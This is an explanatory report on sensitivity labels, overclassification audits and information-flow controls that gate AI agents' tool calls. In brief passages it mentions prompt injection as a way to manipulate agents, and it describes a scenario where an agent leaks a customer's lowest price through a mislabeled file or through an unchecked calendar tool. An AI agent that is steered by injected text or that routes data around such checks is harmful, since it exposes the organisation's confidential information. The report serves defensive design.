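# Overclassification, outdated labels and information controls for AI agents

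## What is a sensitivity label, and what does it decide for an AI agent?

A sensitivity label is a mark on a document or piece of data that shows how restricted it is, such as Secret on an intelligence report or Confidential on a company's sales forecast. Organizations use labels to decide who may open a document, where staff may keep it and whether it may go to outsiders. The US government's system of secrecy labels has run largely unchanged for over seventy years, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the system. The system's designers had human readers in mind, but AI agents, which are programs that open files and send messages on a user's behalf, now read labeled documents too. Security engineers are building software that checks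 the label before it lets an agent act.

The same annual report lists overclassification among the system's longstanding problems. Overclassification means marking information as secret when the rules do not justify it, or at a higher level of secrecy than they justify. Companies make similar mistakes with labels that are not based on secrecy law, so two broader terms are useful. Over-labeling means giving data a higher label than its sensitivity warrants, and under-labeling means giving it a lower one.

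### Classified information

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, December 2009) governs US national security classification, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms that it was still the governing text in August 2026. The order sets three levels according to the harm that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations. Where there is significant doubt, the order tells officials to choose the lower level or not to classify at all.

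Original classification is the first decision that a fact is secret. Only the President, the Vice President and officials with written authority may make it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) counted 1,661 such officials in fiscal year 2024. Whoever makes the decision also sets a date or event that ends the secrecy. The standard term is ten years if they cannot determine an earlier date, and the usual limit is 25 years.

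Derivative classification is the marking of new documents that reuse a classified fact. Most people with a security clearance may do this. An analyst who paraphrases a Secret report copies the Secret mark onto the new document, or looks the fact up in a classification guide, where officials list which elements of a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. If the sources expire on different dates, the analyst must use the longest period. Nearly all marking is derivative. Price (2017), in *National Archives*, gives ISOO's totals for fiscal year 2016 as 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative markings for each original decision. The order requires derivative classifiers to respect the original decision, so the person who marks a document usually has no power to correct the judgment behind the mark.

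To read classified information, a person needs a favorable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that they require this specific information for a lawful government task. A Secret label alone therefore doesn't determine who may read a page, because someone still has to judge the need. The label stays in force until declassification, which means lowering or removing it. In government, that takes an official decision or the arrival of the expiry date. Under Obama's order, information stays classified even after a leak has made it public.

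### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Typical examples are personal records, companies' proprietary data and police investigation files. Agencies used to invent their own markings for such material, and a 2010 executive order was meant to replace these with a single program. The detailed rules are in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016).

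Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is divided into categories rather than the levels used for classified information. An authorized holder is anyone the rules permit to designate or handle CUI, regardless of rank. The holder decides that an item belongs to a category in a public registry and puts "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" at the top of the document. The test for sharing is also looser than for classified information. Agencies should give access when it serves a lawful government purpose and no law or approved restriction prohibits it. Marking something as CUI when it does not qualify can count as misuse.

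At the end of fiscal year 2024, only half of the 82 departments and agencies that ISOO tracked had completed a CUI policy, so an AI agent that works across agencies will encounter new CUI marks, older agency marks and documents with no mark. In Notice 2026-07, ISOO (2026) called the CUI program essential for protecting information consistently and for sharing it, including for use with AI.

### Company labels

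Administrators at each company define its sensitivity labels. A common set is Public, Internal and Confidential. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, the guide to the labeling tools in its office software, gives Personal, Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential as an example. An employee then picks a label for each file or email, or the software assigns one, either by default to every new document or when it detects sensitive content such as an account number.

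Administrators also choose what each label does. It can encrypt the file, add a watermark, let one group edit while another only reads, or only display its name. A "Confidential" label may restrict a file to twelve people at one company and just add a line of text to the footer at another. The label is stored as plain text in the file's metadata and travels with the file, so other programs, including AI agents, can read it.

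### Why the label matters more to an agent

Notice 2026-01 (ISOO, 2026) follows the US standards institute NIST in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. An AI agent is such a system with tools attached, usually built around a language model. It can search a mailbox, open a spreadsheet, send an email or publish a page, one step after another, with little or no human involvement in between.

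Labels determine what data an AI agent may take in and what it may do with data it has already read. The ISOO notice forbids agency staff to enter classified information or CUI into any AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to an environment that does not meet the standards for that information. To control what an agent does with data it has read, engineers use information-flow control, a security method that attaches labels to data, carries them along as the data is used, and blocks flows the labels forbid. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for agents in which a policy engine, a separate program, checks the labels before each tool call and then allows the call, blocks it, or asks a human.

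Some sensitivity labels, like Confidential, describe the kind of information a document holds. Others are access lists of the people who may receive it. In Microsoft's example, a user called Alex asks an agent to answer his email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both messages, its reply may go only to people allowed to read both. Only Alex is, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco without approval.

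Designers tie an agent to labels instead of relying on the model's discretion because models make mistakes and attackers can manipulate them. Microsoft advises designers to assume that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's error or a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. A label check works the same way even when the model is mistaken or has been manipulated. The alternative of having people approve every consequential step scales poorly, and they stop paying attention.

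This arrangement relies more on the label than people do. A colleague who opens a file may also know that its author marks everything Confidential, or that the product it describes went on sale in March. If the material is classified, she can't simply ignore the label, but she can call the author, write an unclassified version, or challenge the label, which Obama's order encourages holders to do when they believe it is improper. An agent can go through thousands of files in the time she takes to make one call, and the software that supervises the agent acts on their labels.

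Under the same order, a collection of unclassified items may itself be classified if the items together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. An agent could produce such a collection by condensing five hundred unclassified travel records into one table, even if every record was labeled correctly.

### Five ways a label can fail

A label can be too high, too low, missing, inconsistent between labelers, or out of date. ISOO's inspectors found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined in fiscal year 2024, though the most common fault was a missing list of sources rather than a wrong classification level.

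Labels that are too high keep information from people who could properly have it. This can happen even when the label is right for the document as a whole. US classified documents must show which portions are classified and which are not, and the CUI rules encourage the same practice, but a file under Microsoft's scheme carries a single label. If one paragraph of a ten-page plan is sensitive, the other paragraphs inherit its label. An agent that reads the plan inherits the label too, even if it needed only the meeting date on page one.

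Labels that are too low expose information. Default labels are one cause. For example, a spreadsheet of salaries keeps the label General because the blank file had it. Microsoft warns that default labels, and rules that force users to choose a label before saving, can both lead to inaccurate labeling if nobody trains the users.

When a document has no label, whoever or whatever reads it next has to decide how to handle it. Under the eCFR's text, the holder of CUI must still protect it even if it is unmarked. A trained official can recognize a medical record without a banner, but software that looks only for the banner cannot. Its designer has to decide in advance whether to treat unmarked files as open, which risks leaks, or as restricted, which blocks much harmless work.

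Labels are inconsistent when two people label the same material differently. For example, one employee may label a contract General while another labels a copy Highly Confidential. Each may have a defensible reason, but what the agent may do then depends on which copy its search returns. Written guidance should reduce these differences but does not always do so. Of the nine classification guides that ISOO reviewed in fiscal year 2024, three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the individual user.

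A label can also start out correct and become wrong. Label decay is the growing mismatch between a label and the data's true sensitivity as events, content, rules or storage change. The rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) allow some decay. When the end date on a CUI document passes, holders may treat the information as free of controls, and they need not strike out the old marking unless they reuse or release the information. Markings from before the CUI program are void, but many remain on documents. A person who knows the rules will ignore both kinds of marking, but a program that matches the words will keep restricting the file. In Microsoft's system, deleting a label from the company's scheme does not remove it from existing files, which keep its protections. A label can also become too weak, as when a routine supplier review becomes sensitive on the day the company opens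 talks to buy that supplier.

### A price list and a memo

Suppose a sales manager at a pump manufacturer asks her agent to answer a customer who wants forty pumps. The company labels data Public, Internal or Confidential, and only Public data may be emailed to an outside address. The agent searches the shared drive and opens the current price list, marked Public, and a memo on delivery times, marked Confidential. The memo contains only dates that the company has already posted on its website, but its author used a template that defaults to Confidential and never changed the label.

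When the agent opens the price list, the software labels the agent's working memory Public. When it opens the memo, the software raises the label to Confidential, because anything the agent writes from then on may draw on either file. The agent drafts a short reply with a price and a delivery week, and the draft is also labeled Confidential. When the agent tries to send it, the policy engine compares the label with the customer's outside address and stops the email or asks the manager to approve it. The email would have gone out if the agent had never opened the memo. Once the agent has opened it, the result is the same even if the reply quotes only the price list, because the software tracks which files the agent has read and does not determine which of them shaped a given sentence.

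In the opposite error, the memo records the lowest price the company would accept from this customer, but its author has left it marked Public. Both files are Public, so the draft is Public and the email passes the check. If the agent, trying to be helpful, mentions that the company could come down to that price, the customer learns it before the negotiation begins. The manager could look into the blocked email in the first case, but this error produces no warning, so the company may never learn that the customer knew its lowest price.

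In both cases the software followed its rule, but the labels were wrong. In an enforcement error, the label is right but the software fails to act on it. For example, the memo might be correctly labeled Confidential, but the agent still sends the customer the lowest price in a calendar invitation because nobody connected the calendar tool to the policy engine. Current systems have such gaps. Microsoft describes its support for flow control in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, as experimental and without full tool coverage.

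Engineers can close an enforcement gap by extending the checks to more tools, but this doesn't correct a memo's wrong label. It can even increase the harm from over-labeling. Once the checks also cover the calendar tool, the agent that read the harmless delivery memo can no longer send the customer an invitation with the delivery date in it.

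## How often do governments classify too much?

In 2004 the Defense Department's deputy under secretary for counterintelligence and security told a congressional hearing that, by her own estimate, 50% of the department's information might be overclassified. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites her figure. It included information that deserved protection but was classified at too high a level, such as a Top Secret page that should have been Secret. Federal auditors have also checked classified documents individually and found error rates from about 10% to 100%. The rates vary so much mainly because some auditors checked whether the information deserved to be secret, while most checked whether the page carried the required marks.

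### Does the information deserve its classification?

GAO's auditors read 111 documents that five offices under the Secretary of Defense had recently classified. They compared the documents with the criteria in the executive order then in force and questioned the classification of 29, or 26%. In 16 instances, they doubted that everything marked classified met the criteria. In ten, similar information in the same document seemed to be treated differently, and in five, the stated reason for secrecy did not fit the contents.

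GAO put its questions about 29 documents to the five offices, because an auditor's doubts do not prove an error. Three offices replied, covering 17 of the documents. In 13 of those 17, GAO had questioned the need to classify all of the information marked Confidential or Secret. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that information in a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential. They took no position on three more. The other two offices never answered about their 12 documents. Officials therefore conceded overclassification in six of the 111 documents (5%), while GAO had doubts about 29 (26%), and nobody settled the remaining cases. GAO did not draw a random sample, because the total number of classified documents in the department was unknown, and it warned against applying its percentages to the whole department.

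The Information Security Oversight Office published a much larger check the same year, the *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access at the National Archives* (2006). Agencies had searched records on the Archives' open shelves for secrets that earlier reviewers had released by mistake, which led the Archives to withdraw at least 25,315 records. The auditors assessed whether 1,353 of these still met the standard for classification and found that 64% clearly did, 24% clearly did not and 12% were questionable. J. William Leonard, who directed the office, concluded in the *ISOO Director's Message* attached to the audit that even trained classifiers with the latest guides at hand had been clearly right only 64% of the time.

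Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, went further in the Federation's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*, calling the audit in effect a snapshot of classification throughout the government. The sample is too unusual to support that claim. It consisted of historical records that agencies had picked out because they suspected a problem, and the share that clearly met the standard ranged from 50% to 98% depending on which re-review they came from.

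Some of the wrongful withdrawals in the 24% were also deliberate. The CIA withdrew many unclassified records to disguise which records held the information it wanted to protect. In one collection of 55 boxes, its reviewers first proposed releasing 32% of the flagged records in full. The agency then withheld all the flagged records and a roughly equal number of unclassified ones, 3,147 altogether. It classified other records, often 50 years after their creation, only because a CIA official's name was on the list of recipients. The 24% therefore measures how often agencies wrongly withdrew public records, not how often analysts classify new reports too highly.

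A 2010 law, the Reducing Over-Classification Act, ordered inspectors general, the independent auditors inside federal departments, to study overclassification in 2013 and again in 2016. In the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013), inspectors judged 23 of the 220 classified documents they reviewed, about 10%, to be misclassified or overclassified. They did not divide the 23 between the two groups, but elsewhere they describe "several" cases of misclassification and only "a few" of overclassification, so the rate for overclassification alone was probably well under 10%. They did not believe anyone had used those classifications to hide wrongdoing or avoid embarrassment.

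For the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain Classification Requirements* (2013), auditors used their judgment to choose 141 documents that covered a broad range of the department's classified work. They saw no sign of widespread misclassification but found several documents that presented unclassified information as classified. They did not publish a percentage of documents misclassified. The department reported more than eight million classification decisions that year, nearly all of them at the FBI, and 56 of the 141 documents came from the FBI.

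In one case, an FBI official had classified a nomination to the terrorist watchlist because he was following the practice of an agency where he used to work. He agreed that it should have been unclassified. The department's National Security Division had classified a report that mentioned secret FBI material but gave none of the details that would have justified secrecy. Two divisions had marked standard passages citing public laws as classified in documents that were otherwise properly classified. One official accepted the criticism. Another argued that the choice of law could expose the nature of a secret program, though he conceded that general statements of policy should stay unmarked. His argument had some merit. Substantive audits are hard partly because the auditor needs to know what an adversary could infer from a sentence as well as what the sentence contains.

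National policy does not define overclassification, so the Justice and Defense inspectors general both used a working definition from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The Justice auditors stated that it covered both information classified at too high a level and information that should not be classified at all. The Defense inspectors repeated the definition without that clarification. Even the percentages that concern substance may therefore reflect slightly different errors.

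### Are the markings correct?

Most published error rates cover mistakes in the form of the label. Besides a classification level such as Secret, a classified US document must show who classified it, the source of the classification, the date when secrecy ends and which portions are classified. An auditor can check these items against a list without knowing anything about the document's subject.

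GAO found 213 errors on this test, with at least one in 93 of its 111 documents, or 84%. GAO's separate summary gives 92 documents and 83%. In 42% of the documents the classifier left out required details of the sources, and 25% had improper declassification instructions. The timing probably made the results worse. All the documents dated from after September 2003, when new marking rules took effect, but the department did not issue its own interim guidance on the rules until April 2004.

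In 2013, the Defense inspectors found discrepancies in 70% of the 220 documents they reviewed. More than half had a fault in the block of text that records who classified the document and on what authority, and some still cited the executive order that Obama's order had replaced. Every email they reviewed had an error in marking or classification. The Justice auditors counted 357 marking errors in the 141 documents they reviewed. None of the documents that drew on several sources cited those sources properly.

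The Department of Homeland Security had much better results. DHS OIG (2016) found 48 marking errors in 269 classified documents, so at most 18% of the documents had an error, a rate similar to its 2013 finding. The 34% that ISOO reported for fiscal year 2024 should also be grouped with these figures on marking errors, since the most common fault was a missing source list.

| Review | Documents | Faulty markings | Wrong or doubtful classification |
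|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 111, not random | 84% of documents | 26% questioned; 5% conceded by officials |
| Information Security Oversight Office, 2006 | 1,353 records withdrawn from public shelves | Not the audit's subject | 24% clearly inappropriate; 12% questionable |
| DoD Inspector General, 2013 | 220 | 70%, counting all discrepancies | About 10%, not all of it overclassification |
| DOJ OIG, 2013 | 141, chosen by judgment | 357 errors | "Several" documents |
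| ISOO, fiscal year 2024 | 161 at five agencies | 34%, counting all errors | No separate figure |

Averaging these numbers would be misleading because some measure marking errors and others measure wrong decisions to classify. A report on a real intelligence source may omit its source list and still be rightly Secret, while a perfectly marked memo may contain only public law. The units also differ. The Justice figure of 357 is a count of errors, several of which could come from one document, while GAO's 84% is the share of documents with at least one error.

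Aftergood made this objection to the Defense review in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. He wrote that the inspectors had focused mainly on how officials classify, when the important questions were what they classify and why. Procedural faults are easy to count, and he found the 70% figure interesting but beside the point. He also faulted the inspectors for leaving out declassification and for not asking whether overclassification had contributed to the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. Both had said they believed the government was wrongly withholding the information they released. He wanted the inspector general to rescind the report and start again.

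Aftergood is right about the 70% figure, which can't show whether the Pentagon keeps too many secrets. The inspectors also judged substance in the 23 documents, but his criticism applies to part of that work too. They reviewed 254 classification guides and concluded that the guides gave valid reasons for classification. A valid reason means only that the information falls into one of the order's permitted categories, not that disclosing it would do damage. If a guide is too cautious, thousands of documents can follow it exactly and still pass an audit when the auditors assume the guide is correct.

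Procedural audits are still useful to anyone who wants software to act on labels, because some marking faults change what the software does. A missing classifier's name won't affect a program that reads only the classification level, but it makes it harder for a person challenging the label to find out whom to ask. A missing source list makes it hard to trace a mark to the original decision. A wrong end date will cause the program to keep restricting the document after its secrecy should have lapsed, or to release it too early. The Justice auditors found that classifiers routinely set the end date at 25 years from the document's creation without consulting the guide, and that many who drew on several sources made an educated guess.

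The Justice auditors counted 61 cases of missing portion markings. Without these markings, a program has no way to separate an unclassified paragraph from a Secret one. The auditors also recorded 32 missing or incorrect banners, the lines at the top and bottom of a document that give its overall classification level. They noted that email replies and forwards can repeat a single marking error many times.

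More than 60% of the derivative classifiers whom the Defense inspectors questioned had seen similar information classified at different levels, and most of those used the higher level in their own documents. An auditor who checks one of these documents against its source may find the marking correct, even though similar information is still classified at a different level elsewhere.

The second round of reviews, in 2016, showed little about whether labels had improved. CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general, summarized the work of 13 offices. All 13 found faults in derivative classification in 2013, and 11 did in 2016. Five found overclassification in 2013, and three did in 2016. The drop from five to three does not show that the rate of overclassification fell, because an agency with one overclassified memo counts as much as an agency with ten thousand. DOJ OIG (2016) concluded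 that the Justice Department's security staff had improved their management of classification. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) found that officials had fully carried out two of 13 earlier recommendations and partly carried out the rest.

### Information with too little protection

The 2006 archives audit is also the best evidence of the opposite error. It found that 64% of the withdrawn records it examined still met the standard for classification but had been open to any visitor. If the same share held for all 25,315 withdrawn records, that would be about 16,000. Reviewers had released many of them in the first years of a new declassification program, before agencies had all the required procedures and training in place. Some reviewers had misread their guidance, and some had failed to recognize information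 that another agency needed to review.

Those 16,000 records are a small number compared with the more than one billion pages that agencies had declassified in about ten years. Many of the records were also less dangerous than their formal status suggests. The auditors thought that in a number of cases, withdrawing the record did little to limit the damage, especially if someone had published it elsewhere, and could even draw attention to the record.

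Ordinary document audits are poorly suited to finding labels that are too low. GAO and the Defense and Justice inspectors all sampled only documents that were already classified, so they could have caught a Secret report that should have been Top Secret, but not an unmarked email that should have been Secret. This sampling is part of the reason their reports cover excessive secrecy much more than insufficient secrecy.

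The guides offer indirect evidence that agencies classify too little as well as too much. In the Drug Enforcement Administration's guide, the Justice auditors found two entries on information that foreign governments provide in confidence. Under one, employees were to treat it as unclassified but sensitive for law enforcement, and under the other they were to mark it Secret, with no explanation of when to use which. The Defense inspector general wrote in 2022 that inaccurate or incomplete guides raise the risk of both overclassification and underclassification, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022).

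In 2026, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported on a GAO review of the agency that inspects contractors with access to classified information. The agency recorded 815 violations in more than 4,600 security reviews during fiscal year 2025. Nearly 60% of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. A spill can happen because a label is too low or because an employee copies a correctly marked Secret file to an ordinary laptop. The figures show that protection fails in practice, but they don't measure how often the label was at fault.

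### What the government counts now

ISOO's inspectors check whether documents are overclassified or underclassified, but in its report for fiscal year 2024, ISOO gives only the combined 34% for errors of every kind. The sample also came from an unrepresentative part of the government. Four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced, and the inspectors struggled to find documents to review. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were email replies or forwards.

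The same report gives the decisions of an interagency panel that hears appeals after an agency has refused to declassify something. In fiscal year 2024, the panel decided 14 appeals involving 33 documents. It released 20 documents in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven. This high release rate does not measure how often agencies classify too much, because people appeal when they expect to win and the panel decides whether a document needs protection today. One of the cases concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961. Releasing those papers in 2024 does not show that someone was wrong to classify them in 1961, though it does show that an agency had defended a label that the panel found no reason to keep.

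The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on secrecy, made overclassification one of its main subjects for 2025. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) treats overclassification as a longstanding problem that harms intelligence sharing, but gives no estimate of its size.

ISOO's report for fiscal year 2024 covers costs, staff and the number of officials with original authority, but it doesn't give a total for derivative classification decisions, which numbered about 55 million in fiscal year 2016. Without a total, nobody can convert an error rate into a number of wrong labels.

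The old totals were not reliable either. Agencies usually counted their classification decisions for two weeks in each quarter and scaled the results up to a full year, but they did not all count the same things. GAO found that the National Security Agency's figure fell from 12.5 million in fiscal year 2002 to seven in fiscal year 2003 because the agency had stopped including emails. The Navy multiplied its counts by 429 to account for units it had not surveyed. In 2013, ten of the 13 inspectors general in CIGIE's summary found problems in how their agencies compiled these statistics, and in 2016 seven still did.

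For controlled unclassified information (CUI), ISOO measures whether agencies have set up the program. By the end of fiscal year 2024, half had finished a policy, 51% reported that their physical safeguards were complete, and 41% said the same of their information systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to finish its policy until the end of 2029. These self-reported figures cover rules and equipment, and ISOO's report does not give the rate at which documents wrongly carry or lack a CUI mark. ISOO says that the earlier agency-specific systems led to inconsistent marking and to unclear or needlessly strict limits on sharing, and that the new program has not yet resolved all of these problems. The missing error rate matters for AI agents because an agent on an ordinary government network should meet only unclassified documents, where it would have to follow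 CUI marks.

### How large is the error?

US audits suggest that about 5% to 26% of recently classified documents are overclassified. Defense officials conceded the low figure to GAO, and GAO's auditors questioned the classification of the higher share. Defense inspectors found 10%, though their figure includes some errors other than overclassification. This range describes the particular sets of documents audited and is not a confidence interval for the whole government. Agencies were clearly wrong about 24% of the old records they pulled back from public shelves, or 36% counting questionable cases. Marking errors are more common and vary more, from at most 18% of documents at Homeland Security to 84% in GAO's sample. All of this evidence comes from the United States.

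The 50% estimate from 2004 is higher than any of the audit findings on substance, but those findings do not refute it. The official spoke of information rather than documents, and she included everything classified at too high a level. She may also have counted secrets that the guides require but that she thought unnecessary. An auditor who accepts the guides would consider those correctly classified.

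A better figure would require a random sample, drawn from a complete list of classified records. A department with few secrets can draw one. In 2013 DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general, took a statistical sample of 49 documents from a known total of 248. The government as a whole has no such list, because agencies do not have to account for most of their classified records. If they did, a random sample of 400 documents would be enough to estimate the rate of overclassification to within about five percentage points, provided the reviewers were cleared to read them all and agreed on what counts as an error.

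## How reliable are sensitivity labels inside companies?

Private companies have no counterpart to the inspectors general who audit classified documents. Most of the evidence on company labels comes from interviews, small research samples, technical guidance and firms that sell labeling software. This evidence shows fairly well how labels go wrong, but it is too limited to estimate how often they do.

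### How a file gets its label

Databases are easier to label because the designer knows what each field will hold, such as first names or passport numbers, and can set its label in advance. Documents, emails and videos can contain anything. In *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection*, a draft NIST report, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023) expect most organizations to need several methods for labeling this material.

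The simplest way to label a file is to let its author choose from a menu. The author usually knows the content best, but the result depends on how well each person understands the scheme. Newhouse and colleagues consider manual labeling difficult to do consistently at scale, so its typical error is that similar files get different labels. The right label can also be missing from the author's menu. In one of Microsoft's examples, only the legal department can apply the label Highly Confidential, so an engineer who drafts a file that deserves it has to pick a lower one. By default, Microsoft's software also asks users for a reason when they lower or remove a label, so it takes slightly more effort to correct a label that is too high than one that is too low.

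Software can instead put a default label on every new file, whatever its content. This under-labels sensitive files if the default is low and over-labels harmless ones if it is high.

Pattern-matching rules label a file based on its content. An administrator writes a rule that searches for certain words, or for strings in the format of a credit card or social security number, and the software applies a label or recommends one to the author. Such rules are easy to understand, but a keyword search doesn't account for how the author used the word. A training handout with an invented card number may get a high label, and a paragraph about closing a factory may get none because it contains no telltale number. When a file matches several rules, Microsoft's software applies the most restrictive of the matching labels, so a single false match can raise the label of the whole file.

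A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples people labeled earlier. Newhouse and colleagues think this is probably the most capable automatic method, provided the examples cover every category well. A classifier tends to repeat mistakes in its examples and misjudge kinds of documents missing from them. Its errors can be frequent. When *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) tested a model on emails from the energy company Enron, fewer than half of the emails the model flagged as personal were personal.

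Files can also inherit a label from their location or from another file. A folder is a good guide to a file's sensitivity if the company controls what goes into it, as with a payroll archive that only the payroll system writes to, but a shared folder that everyone uses for everything is a poor guide. Labeling a container may not label its contents. In Microsoft's system, a label on a team site controls who can enter the site, but the files inside stay unlabeled unless someone or something labels them separately. When a file inherits its label from another file, the usual error is that the label is too high, because a harmless extract keeps the label of its source. Similarly, a conversation with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, shows the most restrictive label among the sources of the answer, according to Microsoft's *Protect sensitive info in grounding data*.

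Files from other companies also arrive with labels. Newhouse and colleagues advise the recipient to classify these files again, because the sender may have made a mistake and the recipient may be subject to different laws. They also recommend keeping the original label with the sender's name attached. Without the name, an agent could treat another firm's "Restricted" as equivalent to its own company's.

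### Labels that nobody chose

A company can label all its new files without employees judging how sensitive each one is. Microsoft lets administrators require a label before anyone can save a file, and a default label meets that requirement. Microsoft suggests both settings for extending labeling or basic protection, despite the risk of inaccurate labels.

Suppose a company has 1,000 files, of which 100 are sensitive, and its default label is General. Employees raise the label to Confidential on 40 of the sensitive files and change no other labels. Of the 960 files still marked General, 60 are sensitive, or about 6%. The rate across all files is 10%, so the General label provides little information. The 40 files marked Confidential are all sensitive, because an employee made a decision about each one.

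A high default instead leaves many harmless files overclassified. If the company makes Confidential the default and employees lower the label on 300 of the 900 harmless files, 700 files remain Confidential and only 14% of them are sensitive. A rule against emailing Confidential files to outsiders would then block 600 harmless ones. With either default, every file has a label, so a report on coverage would show 100%.

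A program that reads only a label's name can't distinguish a "General" label that an author chose from one that a new document received by default. This matters when an AI agent uses the label to decide whether a file may leave the company. Recording how each label was applied would help, since a deliberate choice is better evidence of a file's sensitivity than a default.

Practitioners disagree about default labels. Åsne Holtklimpen, who writes about Microsoft's labeling tools, drew several objections when she mentioned them in an October 2026 article. She replied in *You labelled your data. Now prove it means something* (Agder in the cloud, 2026) that organizations spend much more time configuring protection than proving that it works. She gives no survey to support this impression, but it fits the shortage of published tests.

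### How many files have labels?

*Problems in information classification* (Andersson, 2023) cites a 2015 report by Veritas that 54% of organizations' data was unclassified and unlabeled. Veritas sold data-management software, so it had a commercial interest in showing that companies had lost track of their data. The figure is also more than ten years old, and it would be unwise to base any estimate for 2026 on it.

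Many organizations don't know how many files they have, which would be a problem for even a careful survey, as it is for the government's figures. One of Andersson's interviewees described poor inventories and the sudden discovery of data nobody had known about. Another said some organizations had no inventory at all. A company might truthfully report that 90% of the files in its main document system have labels while thousands of unlabeled ones sit on old servers it didn't count.

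### Do employees agree on the right label?

Andersson interviewed eight people, four at an information security consultancy and four at a public authority that works mainly in IT. Several described disagreements over how to classify the same information. A data-protection coordinator at the authority said that these arguments could be long, and that staff usually ended up choosing more protection than necessary to be safe. Others blamed vague guidance. One pointed to definitions that refer to a "high level of monetary loss" but give no amount.

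They also disagreed about how finely to divide the information. One specialist complained that software developers wanted to classify a database row by row, including the timestamps. A consultant said classifying everything object by object was impossible, so people had to work in batches and sometimes split them. If a company classifies a whole customer system as Confidential, even an agent that only looks up the opening hours of a customer's warehouse is handling Confidential data.

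The authority had developed a questionnaire that leads staff to a classification, and one of its security specialists said it saved many hours of discussion. Andersson presents it as a way to reduce subjective judgment. The questionnaire may well make labels more consistent, but nobody in the study tested whether it made them more accurate, and a badly written question could lead everyone to the same wrong label.

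The interviews help explain why labels differ, but they can't show how often, because Andersson did not examine any documents. Most of the eight interviewees were also security specialists, consultants or archivists, whereas the typical company label comes from someone in sales or engineering who wants to save a file quickly.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test of a related kind of disagreement, between a language model's sensitivity ratings and human ones. The model generated records of office tasks for AI agents and rated the sensitivity of the data in each task as low, medium or high. In a comparison of 60 records, its ratings matched the human ratings 60% of the time. If both sides had picked the three ratings at random and equally often, they would have agreed on about a third of the records.

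The researchers reviewed the 24 disagreements and judged the human right in 17, the model right in six, and one ambiguous. The human ratings were therefore wrong in at least six of the 60 records. The researchers concluded that the ratings were too subjective for their purpose and left them out of their later measurements. They attributed much of the problem to the medium rating, whose boundaries were unclear for many tasks. Two employees who know their company might or might not agree more often than a person and a model did on invented tasks. The test shows that raters can reasonably disagree when they use a three-level scale.

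People also disagree on simpler questions than sensitivity. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a well-known collection of scanned documents labeled by type, such as letter, invoice or budget, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Among items labeled as letters, the error rate was 31%, mostly because the items were memos, and the auditors admitted that the two are often hard to tell apart. These labels have nothing to do with secrecy, so the 10.5% can't be used to estimate how many Confidential marks are wrong. But the audit shows that an average error rate can look acceptable while one category is wrong almost a third of the time, so a company that checks its labels should report the results for each label separately.

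### Are the labels correct?

Labels can be tested for accuracy only if the correct labels are known. Government auditors can consult the executive order and the classification guides, but they still left many doubtful cases unsettled. In a company, the correct label depends on the company's own definition of Confidential, which may be a single sentence in a menu.

NIST nearly created the conditions for such a test. The draft guide *Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya et al., 2026) describes demonstrations of labeling tools from five vendors. The project created 25,884 files from fictitious Massachusetts patient records, some with sensitive details and some without. Tools from ActiveNav, IBM and Thales each scanned the full set. ActiveNav's tool labeled 12,431 files "Privacy High" and 10,363 "Health Information High".

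The project's totals show how many labels the tool applied, not how many were correct, because the project's scope excluded error handling and data checking during labeling. Someone could in principle have counted the correct labels, since the project had made the files itself. The settings also differed between products. ActiveNav's had high, medium and low grades, while IBM's put all 12 types of data in a single category, "sensitive personal", including a person's name and passport number but also city, county and state. Under IBM's settings, software working exactly as configured would give a file that mentioned only a patient's county the same category as one with a passport number.

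Cyera's *The Era of Manual Data Classification is Officially Over* calls for future guidance to measure accuracy in large, changing and partly unknown collections of data. Cyera sells classification software and profits if companies give up manual labeling, and the title overstates the case. But the request is reasonable, because a tool that finds invented patient numbers in a laboratory may do much worse on ten years of a real company's email.

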